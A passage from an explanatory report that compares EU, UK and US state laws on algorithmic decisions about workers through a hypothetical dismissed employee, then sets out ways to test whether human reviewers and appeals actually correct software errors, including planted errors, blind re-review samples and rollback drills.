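In California, an employer that relied primarily on software must send a separate written notice when it tells a worker about the decision. Ines's notice would state that the employer had relied primarily on software and that a human had corroborated the output. She could then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data. If it showed four hours of idle time on a day she remembered packing without a break, she might suspect a scanner error, but she would not automatically learn what the officer had checked. The June draft would have given her the corroborating information, the vendor's name and any completed impact assessments.

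SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required employers to notify workers both before and after using the software, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, an analysis by a law firm for employers. Crowell's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* quotes Newsom's objection to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 requires only the notice after use. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) lists the veto of SB 7 as sustained in March 2026.

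Dropping the advance notice makes errors harder to prevent. If Ines had known in January that software was counting her idle minutes, she could have reported the faulty scanner before she lost her job because of it.

### Review on request

A worker who learns why she lost her job still needs someone to review the decision. For solely automated decisions based on a contract or consent, the GDPR lets her demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result, but it doesn't specify how the review must be done. If the same officer spent another 30 seconds on the case, the worker would have to go to a regulator or court to argue that this was not enough.

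The Platform Work Directive's right to review covers even decisions that software only supported. A platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks, precisely and with adequate reasons. A reviewer who has to write such a reply needs to find some facts, which makes rubber-stamping harder. But the directive does not require a different reviewer from the first, and the platform can still refuse to change the decision.

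Colorado also regulates review after the decision. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with SB 26-189. The new law applies from January 2027. When software materially influences an important adverse decision, such as one about employment, the person affected can ask the organization to correct wrong data and provide meaningful human review. The organization has to provide the review only to the extent commercially reasonable, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

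SB 947 gives workers no right to appeal. Early versions of SB 7 did, but Fisher Phillips notes that legislators removed the provision before the final vote. Ines could call the contact person named in her notice and explain about the scanner, but the employer could still do nothing.

### Correction

Article 11 of the directive requires more after a successful review than the other laws here do. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer adequate compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean changing the software or no longer using it, even after a single complaint.

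The directive gives a platform two weeks from the decision to correct it, and two weeks from a courier's request to answer her. A courier who complains on the tenth day may therefore get her answer on the twenty-fourth, after the deadline for correction has passed. The directive does not suspend the decision while she waits. It also provides for compensation where correction is impossible, but a platform that reopens an account could argue that it has corrected the decision and owes nothing for the income the courier lost in the meantime.

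The GDPR lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and claim damages in court. Ines could use it to correct the record of her idle minutes. That would not give her the job back, though it might help her in an ordinary dismissal case.

In California, correction depends on officials. The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue a citation or go to court, and public prosecutors can also bring cases. The commissioner may order temporary relief to "maintain the status quo" until an investigation or hearing ends. If that relief came quickly, it could help Ines about as much as suspensive effect would. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists reinstatement among the available remedies. The act does not mention reinstatement, but it refers to existing enforcement procedures in the state's labor code.

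The law professor Robin Feldman, quoted by SmarterArticles, sums up the main limit as "workers can't sue". The commissioner may choose whether to enforce the law, whereas the June draft required enforcement. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper check of Ines's case, including a test of her scanner, takes two hours of staff time at $40 an hour. Skipping it saves the employer $80, so the penalty alone makes the check worthwhile only if the employer has more than a 16% chance of having to pay. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees in cases that officials bring, which lowers that threshold.

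### Proof that oversight works

An employer can comply with all the duties described so far without knowing whether its reviewers catch any mistakes. The Platform Work Directive and the AI Act also contain rules on the quality of oversight.

Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems effectively. These staff need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These rules address three of the reasons for nominal review given in an earlier section: too little time, no authority, and the personal risk of disagreeing. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights,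 it must act, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system.

The AI Act places duties on both the company that makes a high-risk system and the employer that uses it. The maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs could show that Ines's scanner dropped its connection, if she complains before the employer deletes them.

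Neither law sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer or requires an employer to measure what share of wrong outputs its reviewers correct. "Enough staff" could become a strict standard if regulators checked whether caseloads left reviewers the time each case needs. Ines's employer would then struggle to defend staffing that allows 30 seconds per dismissal. If regulators instead accepted an organization chart and a training certificate, they would learn almost nothing about the reviews.

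### Which rules apply yet?

Several of the strongest duties have mostly not been put into practice yet. Only four of the 27 EU countries met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the Platform Work Directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

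About half of the other countries were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had to urge the government to present a draft. The Bundesrat also suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this because subcontracting is widespread in German food delivery. When a subcontractor employs a courier but the platform's software assigns her work, each company can tell her to complain to the other.

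The delay matters because a directive generally binds governments, not private companies. A courier in one of the 23 late countries can't rely directly on Article 11 against a platform, though courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". Late countries risk fines. Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

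The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems at work were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, so it is debatable whether workers must wait for it too. It will probably be of little use until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply.

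The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that it should fill a gap, because the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive together do not cover every algorithmic management tool used in conventional employment. A program can comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets. On 30 November 2026 they wrote that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December. Adoption by the Commission would only make it a formal proposal. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from proposal to the deadline for writing it into national law, and at that pace a new directive would reach workers at the end of 2031.

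### One dismissal under each law

The table shows what each law would do for Ines once it applies. For the directive, she is assumed to be a courier whose account the platform has closed.

| Law | Does the officer's 30-second approval defeat her rights? | What she could get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not | Much the same |
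| Platform Work Directive | No | Reasons, a reply in two weeks, correction or compensation |
| AI Act | No | An explanation |
| California's SB 947 | No, but it may satisfy the duty to corroborate | A notice and a description of her data |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Probably not | Corrected data and, where reasonable, human review |

The GDPR gives Ines fairly strong rights if she can prove that the review was nominal. The directive doesn't require her to prove this, which helps her considerably because the employer holds the evidence. SB 947 is the law that a nominal review is most likely to satisfy, because the officer can corroborate the score with the same faulty data.

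Ordinary employment law may well help Ines more than any of these. In much of Europe, an employer has to justify a dismissal before a court or tribunal if the worker challenges it, and the scanner fault could be revealed there however briefly the officer reviewed the file. But employers in California can usually dismiss workers without giving a reason, so for most workers there, the notice under SB 947 may be the only sign that software was involved.

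### Employers' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In June a coalition that included the Chamber warned that any misstep would lead to "costly litigation for even the smallest of employers", as the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment reports. Legislators largely addressed the concern about litigation by removing workers' right to sue, but the law still doesn't exempt small firms. If a café with six employees dismisses a waiter mainly because its till software flagged his refunds as suspicious, it has the same duties as Amazon.

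Complying takes that café little work. It has to check the refunds and send a short notice, and it probably dismisses somebody once a year at most. Large employers have more decisions and more tools to keep track of. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer for employers, objected to "having 10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" in a comment to the Guardian quoted by SmarterArticles. In its analysis of the June draft, the committee expected administration to cost the state at least millions of dollars a year, though it did not yet have a proper estimate.

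The objection about scope was stronger against SB 7. Notifying all staff about every scheduling or evaluation tool would produce many notices that nobody reads, and workers might miss the one that mattered. SB 947 avoids this by requiring a notice only after discipline or dismissal. But its definition of an automated decision system covers any process derived from data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially affects people, so an employer may have to ask a lawyer whether a spreadsheet that ranks sales staff counts.

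The coalition also argued that the bill would discourage tools that can reduce bias, an objection that deserves more attention than the complaints about paperwork. SB 947 makes an employer corroborate a dismissal based mainly on a score, but not one based on a manager's hunch. Hoffman and colleagues' hiring study suggests that pushing employers back to unaided judgement could make some decisions worse. A duty to check the facts before any dismissal, whether software or a supervisor suggested it, would avoid this problem. It would also cost employers more and change far more of California's employment law than a bill about software would.

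## How can an organization test whether its decisions can still be reversed?

An employer can test its reviewers and its appeals process to find out how many mistakes they correct. Airports have long planted fake threats in X-ray images of baggage to see whether screeners notice them, and US states have re-investigated random samples of refused unemployment claims since 2001. Such tests are mostly still proposals for people who review AI output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or relies on artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

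### Comparing overrides with known errors

Suppose a delivery platform's software recommends blocking 10,000 accounts in a year. 800 of these recommendations (8%) are wrong, and reviewers override 60 (0.6%). The reviewers therefore caught at most 60 of the 800 errors, or 7.5%. As with the Polish job centres, this is the override rate divided by the error rate.

To measure the error rate, the platform has to investigate a random sample of the recommendations as they stood before review. If it investigates 400 and finds 32 wrong, the error rate is 8%, plus or minus about 2.7 percentage points. If the true rate is at the top of that range, the reviewers caught at most 6% of the errors. Even if it is at the bottom, they caught at most 11%, so their review is weak.

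*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes this comparison for people who oversee AI in software security, but reports no trial of it. Reviewers could easily game it. If managers want more overrides, reviewers can cancel blocks on accounts that nobody has used for months, which raises the override rate without helping any working courier. The platform should therefore check a sample of overrides for whether each one was right and whether it mattered. It must also count the errors that reviewers missed, because if it counts only the cases they overrode, their catch rate will be 100% by definition.

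Reviewers' speed and confidence are poor substitutes for their accuracy, though they are easier to record. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checking an AI agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident with a new display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Planting errors

The platform can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It takes 200 cases in which careful investigators have established the right decision, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them into the normal queue. If reviewers catch 50 of the 200, their catch rate is 25%, with a margin of about 6 points:

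1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.06

Halving the margin would take 800 planted cases.

The best evidence on this method comes from a European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw over four years. The system added the image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to about 3% of bags and recorded whether the screener reported it. Screeners who caught more of the planted threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But the screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones. An organization can therefore use planted errors to compare reviewers and to see whether a team is improving, although the results can overstate the share of real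 errors the team catches.

One reason is that screeners can sometimes recognize a fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate planted images and found that some look unrealistic. The delivery platform seems to have a similar problem, because its reviewers missed 75% of the planted errors but at least 92.5% of the software's own. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate for the software's own errors by the miss rate for independently planted ones, which here gives at least 92.5 / 75 = 1.23. A value above 1 suggests that the reviewers have the same blind spots as the software, though it could also mean that the planted errors were too easy to spot. Reusing errors that couriers have proved on appeal would make the test more realistic but leave out the kinds of error that nobody appeals.

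A reviewer can also score 100% on planted errors by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore propose including correct decisions in the test and calculating

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct decisions rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0. If the platform's reviewers caught 25% of the errors and also rejected 25% of the correct decisions, *d′* would be 0, meaning they did no better than chance. If they rejected only 0.5% of the correct decisions, *d′* would be −0.67 + 2.58 = 1.9. The airport data were not enough to calculate *d′*, because the system did not separate false alarms from bags that screeners rejected for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid.

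If reviewers rely on an automated checker, the organization should test them with and without it. In a numerical example by Gan and Gan, people catch 91% of errors with the checker and 50% without it. An organization that tests only with the checker on would not find out how many errors its reviewers miss when the checker fails.

Planting errors to test reviewers can also change how well they review. People who search for something rare tend to miss it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students also found more of the other Ts. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each target appeared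 in the extra displays. A platform that plants errors all year may get better reviewers, but if it plants them only during one test week, that week's result will overstate how well its reviewers normally catch errors. If it plants only GPS faults, its reviewers will probably get better at spotting GPS faults and little else.

### Is it fair to plant errors in real cases?

A planted error that nobody catches could block a real courier. When an airport screener reports a planted threat, the system identifies it as fake, and the screener has to inspect the real bag again without it. The platform would similarly have to cancel each planted block before it took effect, whether or not the reviewer noticed it. If that safeguard failed, the test would cost a courier her income, so it is safer to test blocks and dismissals with copies of closed cases in which the names have been changed.

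Researchers can plant errors without using live cases. The 2023 mammogram experiment planted wrong suggestions in 12 of its 40 test cases, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that they cut very experienced radiologists' correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5%. But participants in an experiment know they are being studied, and they have no backlog.

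Reviewing 200 copied cases at 12 minutes each takes 40 hours that reviewers could otherwise spend on real couriers' waiting cases. The platform also has to keep the copies out of its statistics and the data it uses to retrain the software.

The platform should also treat reviewers fairly. The airport's screeners knew they were being tested with planted threats, and a platform can likewise tell reviewers that some cases are fake without revealing which. It should also wait for enough results before judging an individual. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted threats a screener must see before differences between screeners' scores mostly reflect skill. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences and 30% is chance, took 125 planted threats on average. Where someone's job depends on the result, they recommend a reliability of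 at least 0.8, which took 214, and ideally more than 0.9, which took 481. If each reviewer saw only 20 planted cases, someone who catches half of all errors could easily score anywhere from 28% to 72%.

The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, goes further than most in suggesting ways to test human reviewers. *Human review*, from its audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" as an option, which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. It gives no evidence on how well this works.

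### Testing appeals

For people who win an appeal, the most useful measure is the time to restoration, which runs from the day the original decision takes effect until restoration is as complete as it can be. Organizations are more likely to stop counting when the reviewer decides or reopens the account. For Anwar Abdella, the Seattle driver, even the reopening was too early to stop.

Leaving out unfinished cases also makes recovery look faster. Suppose a platform wrongly blocks 100 couriers in January and restores 60 of them by the end of March, half of those within 20 days. If it counts only the restored couriers, it could report a median of 20 days, but the median for all 100 is the day on which the 50th courier returned, perhaps day 70. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes tracking the average time to detect and recover from errors, which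 has the same weakness if it covers only errors that have already been fixed.

Time to restoration also covers only people who appealed or whose cases the organization reopened itself. To learn about the others, the organization needs people to decide a random sample of unappealed cases again without seeing the first result. The earlier example had 9,350 unappealed decisions and 142 reversals on appeal. A sample of 300 would probably contain about 26 wrong decisions, which would imply roughly 800 among all 9,350. The organization would then know that appeals had corrected at most 142 / (142 + 800), or 15%, of its errors. The true rate in that example was 12%, so a few weeks' work would have produced a close estimate of a rate the organization could not otherwise calculate.

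US states have done something similar for over 20 years. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state samples 150 refused unemployment claims a year in each of three categories: refusals based on past earnings, on how the person left their last job, and on other matters. Investigators check the facts again with claimants, employers and others. *Workers Denied*, a brief by the worker advocacy group NELP, used the results to calculate that between 9% and 19% of all refusals over ten years were improper.

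The programme also publishes an adjusted error rate that leaves out errors the agency or an appeal has already corrected, so comparing the two rates gives a rough estimate of the share of errors that get corrected. In a specimen report for an invented "State ZZ", the U.S. Department of Labor shows 11.55% of refusals over earnings as improper before the adjustment and 10.55% after it. If these were real figures, the state would have corrected 1 / 11.55, or about 9%, of its errors by the time of the investigation. The specimen rests on 128 cases and has a margin of about 6 points, so a real state would need several years of data for a reliable estimate. The estimate would also miss any appeals that succeed after the investigation ends.

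The investigators examine only the issue on which the agency refused the claim, so they know the first result and the review is not blind. To hide that result, the agency would have to mix granted and refused claims and remove the outcome from each file. The investigators also often hear from only one side. In the 2024 figures, they completed about 98% of the sampled refusals but did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the kind of refusal. The Uber fraud reviews in Amsterdam also lacked an interview with the person affected, and reviewers probably miss some errors without one.

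Second reviewers may be unreliable even when they can't see the first result. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 10 people judged the same 50 decisions by a medical AI. Their agreement on whether a decision contained an error was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If second reviewers are this inconsistent, the organization may be measuring differences of opinion rather than errors. If 8% of decisions are wrong, and the second reviewers recognize 90% of those but also mark 5% of the correct ones as wrong, they will report an error rate of 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 11.8%. Having two people judge each case separately, and a third settle their disagreements, would reduce the problem and show how often reviewers disagree.

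A second review can also harm the people whose cases are sampled. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* warns that failing to respond fully can interrupt someone's benefits, and the District of Columbia's Department of Employment Services says the review may affect a claimant's eligibility. An employer that re-examines unappealed dismissals or pay cuts could promise to change outcomes only in the worker's favor. That promise would let a few undeserved outcomes stand, but workers would have much less reason to fear taking part.

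### Rollback drills

The most direct way to test whether an organization could undo a batch of decisions is to try it on a copy of its systems. The platform picks a past week at random, assumes the rule behind that week's blocks was faulty, and works through the reversal with outgoing messages switched off. A drill on 500 blocks from six months ago might go like this.

| Step | Cases still recoverable |
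|---|---|
| Find the block and the account in the log | 480 |
| Recover the data the software used | 410 |
| Find working contact and payment details | 360 |

The platform could fully reopen 72% of the cases. Deleted location data would be the most common reason for failure, accounting for 70 cases, so keeping that data longer would help more than faster software. The platform should also record how many hours the drill took and list what no database can restore, such as a courier's place on a waiting list for a licence. The drill sends no messages, so the platform would have to contact a small sample of former couriers separately to see whether they reply.

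A drill in reversing a week's decisions is easy to pass if the manager chooses a recent week with complete records and has the best engineer on duty. Gan and Gan similarly say that exercises for reviewers should test the specified conditions and not "an impressive demonstration with every resource available". Choosing the week at random and giving no advance notice would make the result more believable.

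Organizations should use drills to time how long people take to halt a system, as Ghanem proposes, and should also time the recovery. Ghanem would let AI isolate a live computer without approval only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. That standard treats an untested rollback as no rollback, which seems right given that Knight Capital made its losses worse by reinstalling its old version. The ICO's list also includes a fallback for when the AI's competence is in doubt, with an agreed period for which it can replace the AI. Organizations should separately test whether staff can do the work by hand during that period.

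IT departments commonly practise restoring backups, but no organization seems to have published the results of a drill that traced a batch of management decisions to the people they affected.

### When to wait for the review

These tests also provide numbers for deciding whether a decision should take effect before or after review. Let *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong, *c* the chance that review catches the error, *L* the loss to the person that a later reversal can't repair, and *D* the cost of waiting. If the platform acts at once, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it waits, it pays *D*, and the errors that review misses still cost *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. Waiting is better if

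*c* × *p* × *L* > *D*

The table uses an error rate of 8% and a loss of $3,000 throughout, for example because a courier loses her car.

| Case | *c* | *c* × *p* × *L* | *D* | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud flag, thorough review | 60% | $144 | $50 | Yes |
| Fraud flag, catch rate from the planted errors | 25% | $60 | $50 | Just |
| Fraud flag, highest rate the overrides allow | 7.5% | $18 | $50 | No |
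| Safety allegation, thorough review | 60% | $144 | $2,000 | No |

Holding a decision for review therefore does little good if the review is a formality. The third row is a reason for the platform to improve its reviews rather than block people at once. Raising the catch rate from 7.5% to 60% would be worth $126 per case, while 12 minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $8 at $40 an hour. If continuing fraud costs $25 for each day of waiting, a thorough review is worth a five-day wait but not a six-day one.

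The rule leaves out the chance that a reviewer wrongly cancels a correct block, which makes waiting less worthwhile. It also depends on someone later reversing the errors that review misses. Most wronged people never appeal, so for them *L* should include the whole loss, even the part a refund could have repaired.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) used the same reasoning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* to consider whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. Developers can still build on preserved land later, but they can't restore the original landscape after building. Someone who compares only today's expected benefits will therefore undervalue waiting, which keeps a choice open until more information arrives. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value". Similarly, a platform that leaves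 the courier's account open can still block it tomorrow, but if it blocks the account today, she may lose her car. In the rule, *c* × *p* × *L* is the option value. It falls to zero if the review will reveal nothing, or if a later reversal can repair all the damage.

Whoever makes the decision often bears little of the loss. The courier bears *L*, while the platform bears most of *D* when the issue is fraud. If the platform expects to pay for only 30% of her loss, through compensation or lawsuits, it will value a thorough review at $43 (0.3 × $144) and block her immediately to save $50. Similarly, in Gan and Gan's model, an organization that bears 30% of the harm from errors retains much less human skill at checking. When its automated checker fails, its staff catch 23% of errors, compared with 50% at an organization that bears all of the harm.

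After a safety allegation, much of the harm from waiting to block an account would fall on passengers or customers, so a platform that ignored their interests might wait too long. The $2,000 in the table is an average that includes a small chance of very serious harm. A platform that blocks the account at once because of that risk can still reduce the courier's loss by paying her usual earnings during the investigation, which would also give the platform a reason to finish quickly.
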